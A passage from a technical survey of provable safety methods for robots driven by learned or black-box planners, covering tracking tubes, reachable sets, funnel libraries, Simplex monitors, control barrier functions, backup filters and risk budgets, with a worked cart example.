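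Let $\bar s$ be the planned state and $\bar u$ the planned control. The machine applies the planned control plus a correction proportional to the error:

$$\dot{\bar s} = A\bar s + B\bar u,\qquad \dot s = As + Bu + d,\qquad u = \bar u + K(s-\bar s).$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the equation for the error $r = s - \bar s$:

$$\dot r = (A+BK)\,r + d.$$

Because the plan has dropped out, a set that contains $r$ for every permitted disturbance works along every plan. This set is the cross-section of a tube around the planned path, and a slow computation finds it in advance. During operation, an optimiser repeatedly plans a short way ahead, enlarging the obstacles by the cross-section and reducing the control limits by the amount the correction may need.

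Suppose the cart's planner may use 1.5 m/s² of acceleration, leaving 0.5 m/s² for corrections. Only the 0.1 m/s wind now disturbs the tracking, so the formula $w^2/\alpha$ gives a margin of $0.1^2/0.5 = 0.02$ metres under the best correcting controller, or 2 centimetres instead of 18. The cart still has inertia, so if the plan reverses it from 0.5 m/s at 1.5 m/s², it travels about 8 centimetres further before turning back. This overshoot is now part of the planned path, so it takes up room only where the cart turns.

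For a nonlinear machine, the error equation still depends on the plan. A controlled system is *contracting* if any two neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least $\lambda$, wherever they are. The error from any plan that satisfies the undisturbed equations then shrinks at that rate, even though the equation depends on the plan. Singh and colleagues note that a tube based on contraction fits around a dynamically feasible trajectory from any planning algorithm.

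In the simplest case, an error of size $\ell$ shrinks at rate $\lambda$ while a disturbance of size $D$ adds to it:

$$\dot\ell \le -\lambda\,\ell + D.$$

The two effects balance at $\ell = D/\lambda$. Most machines contract only if distance is measured with suitable weights, for example by counting a velocity error of 1 m/s as equivalent to a certain number of metres. A *contraction metric* is a matrix $M(s)$ that supplies these weights and may vary with the state. If its eigenvalues always lie between $\underline m$ and $\overline m$, the bound in ordinary units is

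$$\|s(t)-\bar s(t)\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\overline m}{\underline m}}\left(e^{-\lambda t}\,\|s(0)-\bar s(0)\| + \frac{D}{\lambda}\big(1-e^{-\lambda t}\big)\right).$$

The square root is the conditioning factor, which converts the disturbance into weighted distance and the resulting error back. Each conversion uses the worst-case direction.

The cart shows how much this factor matters. Let $\nu$ be the difference between the cart's velocity and the planned one, and let the correction be $-24.5\,e - 7\,\nu$. Measured by

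$$\ell = \sqrt{e^2 + (e+\nu/3.5)^2},$$

the error shrinks at exactly $\lambda = 3.5$ per second. With wind of $D = 0.1$ m/s, $D/\lambda$ is 2.9 centimetres. The general conditioning factor for this metric is 7.1, which gives a bound of 20 centimetres and wipes out the advantage over the any-planner margin. However, the wind acts directly only on the position gap, and only the position gap matters for obstacles. Using both facts reduces the factor to $\sqrt 2$ and the margin to 4.0 centimetres. The true worst case for this controller is about 3.3 centimetres, and the correction needs at most 0.47 m/s², which is within the reserve.

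The exponential term in the bound describes how an initial error shrinks, with only 3% left after one second. The FaSTrack bound does not guarantee this recovery after a sudden push. But recovery also requires control authority, and a sudden displacement of 10 centimetres would need a correction of 2.45 m/s². That is far above the 0.5 m/s² reserved, so the proof would not apply.

Singh and colleagues objected in 2018 that computing dynamically feasible plans quickly was a major difficulty. Gao, Lu and Kingston's fast planner has since weakened that objection. Finding a good metric for a complicated machine is still hard, so some researchers train neural networks to represent one (see the section on margins estimated from data).

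### Every member of a family of trajectories

Suppose every plan is a circular arc driven at constant speed. Two numbers, the turning rate and the speed, describe the plan completely. *Reachability-based trajectory design* (RTD), the method of Kousik and colleagues, uses short descriptions like this one. Before the robot moves, a computer works out which points on the floor the robot might touch while attempting each arc. The result is a set of pairs $(x,k)$, where $x$ is a position the robot might touch while attempting the trajectory with parameters $k$.

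To allow for imperfect tracking, the computation adds an error term to the planning model:

$$\dot\zeta = f(t,\zeta,k) + g(t,\zeta,k)\circ d(t),\qquad -1\le d_i(t)\le 1.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the planned state, $f$ describes the planned motion, and $g$ bounds how fast the real robot can drift from it in each coordinate. The function $d$ determines the drift, and $\circ$ denotes multiplication entry by entry. The reachable set contains the outcome of every possible $d$. Because each plan starts from the robot's predicted state, the allowance for tracking error is zero at first and grows along the plan.

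The computer represents the set by a polynomial $w(x,k)$ that is at least 1 at every reachable pair. It finds this polynomial by *sum-of-squares programming*, which proves that an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The technique can also produce any-planner bounds. Singh and colleagues used it for a model with eight state variables, which the grid method could not handle.

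During operation the robot uses the set in the other direction, to find out which plans could hit an obstacle it has just detected. If $J(k)$ is the cost of a plan, the planner solves

$$\min_k\ J(k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w(p,k)<1\ \text{ for every obstacle point } p.$$

The software cannot check all of an obstacle's infinitely many points, so it enlarges the obstacle slightly and samples its outline densely enough that the robot's body cannot pass between the samples. For a simulated Segway 76 centimetres wide, Kousik and colleagues enlarged the obstacles by 1 millimetre and placed points 5.5 centimetres apart along straight edges. The reachable set includes the allowance for tracking error, so the allowance differs from one arc to the next.

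Every plan also leaves room to stop. The Segway used in the hardware tests had a top speed of 1.25 m/s and replanned every half second. Its plans lasted one second, so each covered up to 1.25 metres. The robot drove at most 0.625 metres before the next plan was due, and it needed at most another 0.625 metres to stop. If the optimiser found no new safe plan in time, the robot could brake within the region already cleared for the old plan. For this to work, the sensor range must be at least $(1+0.5)\times 1.25$ metres plus twice the position error, or about 2.2 metres. The Segway's laser scanner was accurate up to 4 metres.

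Kousik and colleagues assume without proof that the error term $g$ bounds the tracking error. They simulated the detailed model from many starting conditions and fitted polynomials that lay above all the error curves. A starting condition they did not sample could produce a larger error, which the proof would not cover. They also tested, but did not prove, that braking stays inside the reachable set. Singh and colleagues suggest that an any-planner computation could supply the missing error bound. That would also bring back some of the pessimism that RTD avoids.

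With RTD, the Segway reached its goal in 96.3% of 1,000 simulated rooms and never collided. A random-tree planner with the same time limit, and with obstacles enlarged by 7 centimetres more than the robot's radius, reached the goal in 78.2% of rooms and crashed in 2.4%. The simulated robot followed the same detailed model that produced the error samples, so these runs test the planning method more than $g$.

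The slow part of the method needs a lot of memory. For a car-like robot, one reachable set needed 504 gigabytes, and the next more accurate version was too large for a computer with 3.5 terabytes. Kousik and colleagues split the model into two parts to get around this. They also computed 42 sets for different starting speeds, wheel angles and headings, because a set that covers only a narrow range of starting conditions can be smaller.

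### Every manoeuvre in a library

Majumdar and Tedrake restrict the plans further, to a finite library of manoeuvres. Each manoeuvre has its own controller and a *funnel*, a tube that contains the machine at every moment if it starts inside the tube's opening. With $r$ now standing for the deviation from the manoeuvre, the funnel at time $t$ is the set where $V(t,r)\le c(t)$. The proof requires

$$V(t,r)=c(t)\ \Rightarrow\ \dot V(t,r,d) < \dot c(t)$$

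for every permitted disturbance $d$. The machine cannot cross the wall of the funnel, because at the wall $V$ grows more slowly than the limit $c(t)$. The funnel may widen where the manoeuvre is hard to follow and narrow where it is easy. The same optimisation searches for the controller and the smallest funnel. It took 5 to 10 minutes per manoeuvre for a simulated ground vehicle, and 20 to 25 minutes for a quadrotor with twelve state variables.

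Two manoeuvres can follow each other if the end of the first funnel lies inside the opening of the second. Most vehicles behave the same way wherever they are, so the software can move the second funnel to the vehicle's current position, and only the remaining variables, such as velocity and tilt, have to fit. A computer checks in advance which manoeuvres can follow which, and stores the allowed pairs as a network.

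During operation, the planner checks the permitted manoeuvres in order of preference. For each one, it tries to shift the funnel so that the opening contains the vehicle's state and no part of the funnel touches an obstacle. It uses the first manoeuvre for which this works. If none works, the vehicle carries out a failsafe manoeuvre, such as stopping or hovering, which must also be verified from every state in which replanning can occur. With 20 manoeuvres, the ground vehicle's planner ran about 50 times a second even when it had to check them all.

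Comparing funnels can lead to a different choice of path than comparing distances alone. In one simulated case, the vehicle could drive straight between two obstacles or swerve around them. The swerve stayed farther from the obstacles, but its funnel was wide because the vehicle's speed was uncertain, and the proof did not rule out a collision. The straight path was closer to the obstacles but provably safe. A planner cannot distinguish these cases using a single fixed margin for all manoeuvres.

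A finite library has gaps between its entries. For the quadrotor, Majumdar and Tedrake derived conditions under which some manoeuvre always fits, so that the vehicle could fly through a forest of obstacles indefinitely. One condition is that the sideways gap between obstacles is at least the width of the widest funnel end, including the vehicle's own size, plus the spacing between the end points of neighbouring manoeuvres. Denser libraries reduce this spacing but take longer to compute and search. *PiP-X* (2022), which replans with funnels as the surroundings change, has the same trade-off, with a sparser library giving a coarser plan.

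The computed funnels are also not quite proofs, because Majumdar and Tedrake checked the condition at only 10 to 15 instants per manoeuvre and replaced the equations of motion with cubic approximations. They acknowledge that sampling in time means the certificate is no longer exact. In a test with a 77-gram model aeroplane and 40 manoeuvres, they left out the limits of the control surfaces to save computing time. The aeroplane got through 14 of 15 obstacle courses and clipped a pole in the other. They traced this failure to an aggressive manoeuvre that pushed the control surfaces to their limits, where the funnel was no longer valid.

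### One plan, checked when it is proposed

The narrowest guarantee covers a single plan and has to be worked out again for the next one. Asadi and Sharma (2026), in *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control*, use this approach for a system with 160 state variables. Their controller predicts the future with a much smaller model and calculates how wrong each prediction could be. If $\bar r_j$ bounds the error after $j$ steps, the next bound is

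$$\bar r_{j+1} = \rho\,\bar r_j + \delta_j.$$

The number $\rho$ limits how much the full system can magnify a difference between two states in one step. The term $\delta_j$ bounds the new error that the small model introduces at that point in the plan. The first error $\bar r_1$ is exact, because the controller computes one step with the full model. The safety constraints on later steps tighten as the bound grows.

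With $\rho$ below 1, this is the step-by-step version of contraction. At $\rho = 0.8$ and with a constant $\delta$, the error bound settles at $\delta/(1-0.8) = 5\delta$. In the numerical example of Asadi and Sharma, $\rho$ is 1.215, so the bound never settles. Between the first and sixth steps, the initial error grows by a factor of 2.6 and a constant $\delta$ adds another $7.7\delta$. This growth is acceptable only because the plan is six steps long and must end inside a region where a backup controller can keep the system safe.

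The controller tries small models first and moves to larger ones until a plan satisfies the tightened constraints. In the run Asadi and Sharma plot, it used up to 32 variables near the safety limit and fewer elsewhere. A version without the error bounds used only one variable and repeatedly crossed the limit. The proof covers the error from simplifying the model but excludes outside disturbances and any error in the full model, so wind or an unmodelled load would need a further term.

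### Fitting a black-box planner to each guarantee

A learned planner that nobody has examined can work with any of these guarantees, but only the broadest ones leave its proposals largely alone.

| The guarantee covers | Extra work during operation | What happens to a learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| Every command within limits (FaSTrack, approximate simulation) | Cap commands and reject plans that enter enlarged obstacles | It fits as it is |
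| Every plan the undisturbed machine could follow (tube control, contraction) | Plan with the full dynamics | An optimiser projects its output onto feasible plans |
| Every member of a family (RTD) | Test parameters against obstacle points | It chooses parameters, and an optimiser projects unsafe ones onto the safe set |
| Every manoeuvre in a library (funnels) | Search the library for a funnel that fits | It chooses from a menu |
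| One proposed plan (Asadi and Sharma) | Compute a new error bound each time | The check accepts or rejects its output |

For funnels, the network can rank the manoeuvres, and the software tries them in that order. A bad ranking wastes time or leads to a poor route, but it cannot make an invalid manoeuvre acceptable. The check in the last row applies to any input sequence, so a network, rather than the optimiser, could propose the sequence.

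Projection means replacing the proposed plan with the closest permitted one. For example, a network might propose a path with sharp corners, and an optimiser would then look for the nearest path the machine could follow within the tightened limits. The guarantee applies to the optimiser's result, whatever the quality of the original. The search can fail, though, because obstacles often divide the permitted plans into separate groups. Kousik and colleagues tested an optimising planner that reached most of its goals with ten seconds per plan and none with half a second. Their 2018 test ran in MATLAB, so a current solver would probably do much better, but a machine that depends on projection still needs a fallback for when the search finds no plan in time.

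Projection can also leave the planner repeatedly choosing routes that the safety layer blocks. In one of the simulated rooms, a route planner directed the Segway towards a gap it had classed as passable, but the reachable set ruled out every arc through the gap. The robot braked safely each time and never reached its goal. A learned planner trained without the safety layer could get stuck in the same way, so some researchers train reinforcement-learning agents with the safe set in place.

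## Proofs about checking each action before it is carried out

A safety filter needs only the planner's next command, not a full plan. The proofs therefore deal with states and single commands instead of whole paths, and the planner can be anything that outputs commands.

### A monitor that switches controllers

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents a design intended to let engineers upgrade a controller while the plant keeps running. In a Simplex design, an unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches between it and a verified fallback controller. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated their design on a vapour-deposition process used in making semiconductors.

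Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that the monitor has to test whether the next state is *recoverable*, meaning inside the fallback controller's safety envelope. Because of inertia, testing that state only for collisions is not enough.

Take the cart from the earlier proofs and let it roll towards a wall at speed $v$, with $z$ metres to go. It can brake at 2 m/s², and the wind may carry it towards the wall at up to 0.1 m/s. Under full braking it needs $(v+0.1)^2/4$ metres to stop, which leaves a clearance of

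$$h(z,v) = z - \frac{(v+0.1)^2}{4}.$$

The state is recoverable as long as $h\ge 0$. At 0.5 m/s, the cart has to be at least 9 centimetres from the wall.

A monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds must account for what could happen before its next check. If it reads only the state, as in classic Simplex, it has to allow for the worst command the planner could send. Full acceleration would bring the cart 7 centimetres closer and leave it moving at 0.7 m/s, and it would then need another 16 centimetres to stop. The fallback controller must therefore take over at 23 centimetres. A monitor that also reads the command can switch later, at 15 centimetres if the planner proposes to coast and at 9 if it proposes full braking.

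For machines with linear dynamics and linear limits, a standard optimisation produces both the fallback controller and the switching rule. Mehmood and colleagues note that no direct method exists for nonlinear machines, which they see as an obstacle to wider use of Simplex.

### Value functions and barrier functions

The function $h$ for the cart is also a value function of the kind that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes, with clearance in place of tracking error. It gives the smallest clearance that will occur under the best control and the worst wind, so larger values are now better. Gao and colleagues describe the least restrictive filter based on such a function $V$:

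$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } V(s)>0,\\[2pt] u_{\text{safe}}(s) & \text{if } V(s)=0.\end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{safe}}$ is the control that raises the value fastest against the worst disturbance. FaSTrack's tracking controller is similar in that it needs to act only at the edge of its bound. With a check every 0.1 seconds, the threshold can't be zero. For the cart at 0.5 m/s, it has to be 14 centimetres of clearance (23 minus 9).

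This filter does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed a more gradual method. At every step, a small optimisation finds the command closest to the planner's that satisfies an inequality:

$$\min_u\ |u-u_{\text{plan}}|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(s)\cdot f(s,u)\ \ge\ -\kappa\,h(s).$$

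A function $h$ is a *control barrier function* if there is always a permitted command that satisfies the inequality. The general version allows any increasing function of $h$ on the right that is zero when $h$ is zero. At the boundary, where $h=0$, the inequality is the invariance condition given earlier. Inside the envelope, it limits how fast the clearance may shrink. With $\kappa = 2$ per second, a clearance of 30 centimetres may shrink at no more than 60 centimetres per second.

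For the cart, with the worst wind, the inequality becomes a limit on acceleration:

$$a \le 2\left(\frac{\kappa\,h}{v+0.1}-1\right).$$

At 0.5 m/s, the filter then requires the following:

| Distance to wall | $\kappa = 2$ per second | $\kappa = 10$ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 69 cm | any command | any command |
| 39 cm | coast or brake | any command |
| 24 cm | brake at 1 m/s² or more | any command |
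| 15 cm | brake at 1.6 m/s² or more | coast or brake |
| 9 cm | brake at 2 m/s² | brake at 2 m/s² |

With a small $\kappa$, the ride is smoother but the filter intervenes much earlier. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) extends this adjustment to filters built from controlled invariant sets, which usually act only at the set's boundary. It builds the barrier function from the factor by which the set would have to be scaled for its boundary to pass through the current state.

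The optimisation has a solution for the cart at every recoverable state because $h$ includes the true braking distance. A less careful choice of $h$ can leave it with no solution. Suppose an engineer requires that the approach speed, including wind, never exceed five times the distance, so that $h = 5z-(v+0.1)$. At 12 centimetres and 0.5 m/s the cart is on the boundary, and the inequality requires braking at 3 m/s², which the cart can't do. The optimisation then has no solution, although ordinary full braking would stop the cart within 9 centimetres. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety constraints and actuator limits, and derives tests that show in advance where the optimisation will stay solvable. Without such a proof, the filter needs another fallback for when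 the optimisation fails.

### Checking a whole escape manoeuvre

An alternative to computing the envelope in advance is to simulate an escape each time the planner proposes something. Let the planner drive for a time $T_S$ and the fallback controller for a time $T_B$ after that. The check succeeds if

$$s(t)\ \text{is safe for } 0\le t\le T_S+T_B \quad\text{and}\quad s(T_S+T_B)\in \mathcal S_0,$$

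where $\mathcal S_0$ is a small set in which the fallback controller can hold the machine for ever, such as standing still in a lay-by.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three filters built on this idea. *Model predictive shielding* sets $T_S$ to a single check interval. *Gatekeeper* searches for the longest $T_S$ that passes and lets the planner continue if it finds one. A *backup control barrier function* applies a barrier inequality all along the predicted escape and changes the command as little as possible. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the planner's command in every state where model predictive shielding does.

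In their simulations, a robot had to travel down a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a pocket at the side. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then reached the goal, and the planner's commands passed unchanged 87.5% of the time. With model predictive shielding or the backup barrier function, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal, and the commands passed unchanged 55.3% and 28.8% of the time, respectively. Past a certain point in the corridor, turning back means a collision while driving on is safe, and a filter that only tests turning back cannot use that option.

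These are averages over five runs in a scenario that suits gatekeeper. The longer search also needs more information, because the check must forecast both the planner's and the obstacle's behaviour for up to ten seconds. If a learned planner's outputs vary at random, the forecast is valid only if the machine carries out the exact commands that were simulated.

Mehmood and colleagues leave both the planner and the fallback controller unverified. In their *black-box Simplex*, the planner supplies one command and the fallback controller extends it into a sequence. The monitor accepts the sequence only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that carrying it out and then repeating its last command forever keeps the machine safe under every permitted disturbance. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. If the monitor rejects a sequence, the machine carries out the next command of the stored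 sequence.

The safety proof is a short induction. The machine starts with a stored command sequence that is permanently safe. After it carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. The proof doesn't assume that either controller is correct. It also holds for a monitor that rejects every new sequence, which would make the planner useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the planner keeps full control if each of its commands leaves the machine recoverable, the fallback controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence.

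They tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards each other across a circle. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks for collision avoidance, trained for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor in place and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Four aircraft stayed safe either way, but the networks alone sent them on much larger detours and kept them 5,342 feet apart, compared with 1,600 feet under the monitor. Fifteen aircraft came no closer than 1,500.5 feet. The monitor predicted these flights by plain simulation without disturbances, so the tests do not show how the design copes with wind.

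### When a check does not finish in time

The F-16 code simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, so simulating a minute of flight for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds. Because the monitor has to decide every two seconds, many such checks would be late without parallel processing.

Black-box Simplex treats a late answer as a rejection. The monitor abandons the computation, and the machine continues with the last accepted sequence. The same rule covers a planner that crashes or enters an endless loop. For the cart, the stored sequence might be to coast for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. If the next check misses its deadline, the cart starts braking, and the planner regains control once a later check succeeds in time. Gatekeeper can leave the planner in control for longer after a missed deadline. If an earlier check cleared six seconds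 of planner control before the escape, the planner may continue until those six seconds end.

Delays then reduce performance but do not invalidate the proof, provided that the stored sequence allowed for everything that could happen in the meantime. Allowing for everything gets harder the longer the machine relies on the sequence. In tests with seven simulated robots, Mehmood and colleagues found that uncertainty in the robots' velocities made the predicted regions grow with every step, because a fixed list of commands does not correct errors. Computing these regions took only about 2 milliseconds because the robots' dynamics were linear.

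A monitor that only raises an alarm has no stored plan, so it must warn early enough for the emergency manoeuvre to finish. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) calculate how early in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. If new measurements arrive every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the manoeuvre takes $h$ seconds, each check must cover the next $2\varepsilon+h$ seconds, because it may take up to $\varepsilon$ to finish and its verdict must hold for another $\varepsilon$ until the next one is ready. With measurements every 0.1 seconds and a two-second stop, each check must cover 2.2 seconds.

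Their monitor verifies a neural barrier function only in the region the machine could soon reach. For one network, verifying the whole state space had not finished after two hours, while the local checks in a simulated satellite approach took less than 16 milliseconds on average. Their theorem requires every check to finish within the 100-millisecond interval, and a low average does not guarantee this.

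Doing the slow computation before the system runs makes it much easier to check each action in time. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) computed in advance the states from which each fallback controller could recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller. Their monitor predicts the state that a proposed command would lead to, and accepts the command if at least one fallback controller could recover from there. On a wheeled robot with a control period of 50 milliseconds, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

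A fast and correct check still failed to keep the same robot within its limit, because the equations used in the proof left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers deliberately reversed its steering commands. In 4,000 simulations with those equations, predicting one control period ahead was always enough. On the real robot, the same setting allowed deviations of up to 11 metres. Predicting half a second ahead still led to three violations. At three quarters of a second, the robot stayed within 0.7 metres, but that prediction time came from trial runs, not from the proof.

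### Repeated proposals defeat a check of single actions

Suppose a drone must land and all ten spots within view are unsafe. A statistical test examines each spot with its own noisy measurement and wrongly accepts an unsafe spot 5% of the time. If the planner proposes one spot after another until the test accepts one, the probability of an unsafe landing is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} = 0.40.$$

With fifty spots, the probability is 0.92. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, use an example of this form to show that an error rate per proposal does not limit the error rate of the whole system. This can happen without any bad intent, because learned planners are normally run so that they propose again after a rejection. The figures assume independent errors. If the errors always occurred together, retrying would not raise the probability,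 and if no two ever coincided, ten tries would raise it to 0.50.

The remedy is to control a different event. Call an action *bad* if it would leave the fallback controller without a guaranteed recovery. Let $\hat A$ be the set of all actions that the check would admit at this moment, whether or not the planner proposes them. The check is *setwise sound* at level $\bar\alpha$ if the probability that $\hat A$ contains any bad action is at most $\bar\alpha$. Wan and colleagues prove that, for the worst possible planner,

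$$P(\text{the machine carries out a bad proposal}) = P(\hat A\ \text{contains a bad action}).$$

The left side can't exceed the right because the machine carries out only proposals in $\hat A$. The two are equal because the worst planner knows the true state and picks a bad action from $\hat A$ whenever there is one. A bound on admitting bad actions therefore holds for every planner exactly when the check is setwise sound at that level. Wan and colleagues do not claim that setwise soundness is necessary for safety itself. A bad action only lacks a guarantee, and the machine may remain safe after taking it.

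A designer can build such a check by computing a region that contains the true state with high probability and admitting only actions that are acceptable at every state in the region. If the region contains the true state, every admitted action is acceptable, however many the planner proposes. The region must cover all coordinates jointly, because thirteen separate 95% intervals with independent errors contain the whole state only 51% of the time.

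Simplex monitors and barrier-function filters already have this property when they have the exact state and a correct model, because they apply a fixed rule that rejects every bad action. The result mainly affects checks that score each proposal with a learned critic or a few random simulations.

### A risk budget for a whole run

Over $T$ actions, Wan and colleagues bound the probability of any safety violation by a sum:

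$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\alpha_t + \eta.$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the setwise risk at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the design-time risk, the chance that the safety case for the fallback controller and the model is wrong. The bound stays the same if someone retrains the planner or replaces it partway through the run.

If the total may be 1% over 10,000 actions and the design-time risk is negligible, each action may contribute

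$$\frac{0.01}{10{,}000} = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. If the design-time risk uses up half the budget, each action gets one in two million. At ten actions per second, 10,000 actions take less than 17 minutes. The sum is hardly pessimistic at these levels, since independent failures at one in a million would give a total of 0.995%. To show such a rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about three million trials without a failure.

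A better method avoids adding a new risk at every step. If the estimated region contains the true state throughout the run with probability $1-\Gamma$, and the check derives the admitted set from that region by a fixed calculation, the bound shrinks to $\Gamma+\eta$ however many actions the run contains. The difficulty is then keeping the state estimate valid under any planner. Calibrating it on runs with one planner is not enough by itself, because another planner may steer the machine into conditions where the sensors perform worse.

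All of this depends on a *no-bypass* assumption. The machine carries out a proposal only if it is in the admitted set, and otherwise the fallback controller acts. The planner has no other connection to the motors, and nothing it outputs may loosen the check. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence would break the assumption, since a planner that always reported high confidence would never be checked. A planner may safely narrow the set, for example by listing the actions it might propose. The theorem covers only one gate, so a machine with several separately checked channels needs a new analysis.

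### Blurred sensing forces a choice

Setwise soundness is easy to achieve by admitting nothing. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how useful a sound check can be when the sensors do not reveal the exact state. Take two possible states and an action that is acceptable in one of them and bad in the other. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the setwise risk in the state where the action is bad, and $\beta$ the probability of refusing the action in the state where it is acceptable. Let $\delta$ measure how well the available data distinguish the two states, from 0 for identical data to 1 for data that never overlap. Then

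$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\ \ge\ 1.$$

The check admits the action with probability at least $1-\beta$ in the good state and at most $\bar\alpha$ in the bad one. Because the check uses only the data, these two probabilities can differ by at most $\delta$, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any event. Therefore $1-\beta\le\bar\alpha+\delta$.

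For the cart at 0.5 m/s, coasting for another 0.1 seconds is acceptable 20 centimetres from the wall and bad at 14. Suppose the distance sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. One reading then gives $\delta = 0.55$. If the filter may wrongly admit coasting at most 1% of the time, the inequality requires

$$\beta \ge 1-0.01-0.55 = 0.44,$$

so the filter must refuse at least 44% of the time when coasting would have been fine. The inequality is only a lower limit. The best possible threshold on this sensor's readings refuses about 80% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, $\delta$ is 0.997 and refusals become very rare.

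The extreme case is a doorway that may contain a pane of glass invisible to the sensor. The sensor data are the same with or without the glass, so $\delta = 0$. Any filter that uses only these data and allows driving through glass-blocked doorways at most 1% of the time must therefore refuse at least 99% of open ones.

A machine that can't sense everything around it can still operate safely. The designer may be able to rule out the dangerous state beforehand, for instance by keeping the robot in a building without glass doors. The filter can also allow actions that are acceptable in both states, such as slowing down to take more readings. When no action qualifies, the fallback controller takes over.

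### A permissive filter need not lower the best safe return

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that, under certain conditions, refusals do no lasting harm to a learning planner. In reinforcement learning, a planner improves by trial and error to collect more reward, and its *return* is the total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The theorem compares the filtered planner's return with that of the best planner that never violates safety. A planner that is allowed to crash might earn more, and the theorem does not guarantee that the filtered planner will match it.

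Oh and colleagues start from the largest controlled invariant set that contains no failures. An action is safe if no possible outcome of it leaves this set. Their *perfect* filter $\phi$ passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Then

$$\max_{a}\ Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\max_{a\ \text{safe}}\ Q(s,a).$$

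The planner on the left may propose any action, but the filter outputs only safe ones. It outputs any safe action the planner proposes, so both sides choose from the same actions in every state and their best achievable returns are equal. The filter is part of the environment the planner learns in, so a learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems of this kind also converges here, under the usual conditions such as enough exploration.

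The planner has to train and run with the same filter in place. The simulated Segway headed for a gap that the filter kept closed. A planner trained with the filter gains nothing by doing this and can learn to go around. The theorem does not cover how long the learning takes.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small car had to either reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle, in both cases without crossing a surrounding wall. They trained a neural value function and a fallback controller and used them to build two filters. One compared the learned value with a threshold. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and accepted the action if the car came almost to a stop without a violation.

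In five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The threshold filter allowed some, because the learned value function contained errors, but fewer than occurred with either the same learning algorithm without a filter, where each attempt ended at the first violation, or constrained policy optimisation, which limits the expected number of violations. On the goal task, both filtered planners ended with about the same return as the unfiltered one, and constrained policy optimisation needed much longer training to reach that level. On the circle task, the planner with the simulating filter learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return than all the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped there by removing attempts that would have ended at the wall.

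These results agree with the theorem but do not test it closely, because neither filter was perfect. The tasks were also favourable, because the car could always reach a safe state by stopping and the filter predicted the car's motion with a simulator instead of an imperfect model of a real vehicle.

### Why both results can be true

The theorem of Oh and colleagues and the limit of Wan and colleagues differ in how well the filter is assumed to know the state. The theorem's perfect filter knows the state exactly, so any two states are fully distinguishable and $\delta$ is 1. The inequality then allows a filter that admits no bad actions and refuses no good ones, which is what a perfect filter does. With blurred sensors, $\delta$ falls below 1 for some pairs of states. If it falls far enough, any filter that rarely admits bad actions must refuse some good ones, so it cannot be perfect and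 the theorem no longer applies.

A filter can also be imperfect when it has the exact state. The robot in the corridor had full information, yet two of the three filters blocked safe commands because they checked only one kind of escape. The Safety Gymnasium car has too many variables for the grid method to compute the largest invariant set, so Oh and colleagues had to train an approximation.

With a stricter filter and exact state knowledge, the same argument about options still shows that training can reach the best return the filter permits. That return may be lower than the best safe one. Suppose the cart earns more the closer it coasts to the wall, and its sensor can be wrong by up to 4 centimetres either way. Coasting at 0.5 m/s is safe from 15 centimetres, so the filter can allow it only when the sensor reads at least 19. If the sensor reads 4 centimetres too low, the cart must stay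 23 centimetres away, which is 8 more than safety requires, and further training cannot recover the lost return. A sensor accurate to 1 centimetre would reduce this extra distance to at most 2 centimetres.

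## How large the computed margins are and what they cost

The cart's 18-centimetre margin comes from a formula. For a car, a quadrotor or an aircraft, a computer has to find the tracking error bound numerically, and the published bounds range from 3 centimetres to more than 5 metres. Unless stated otherwise, the sizes here are half-widths, measured from the planned position to the edge of the bound, so each side of an obstacle grows by that distance.

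### Three vehicles on a grid

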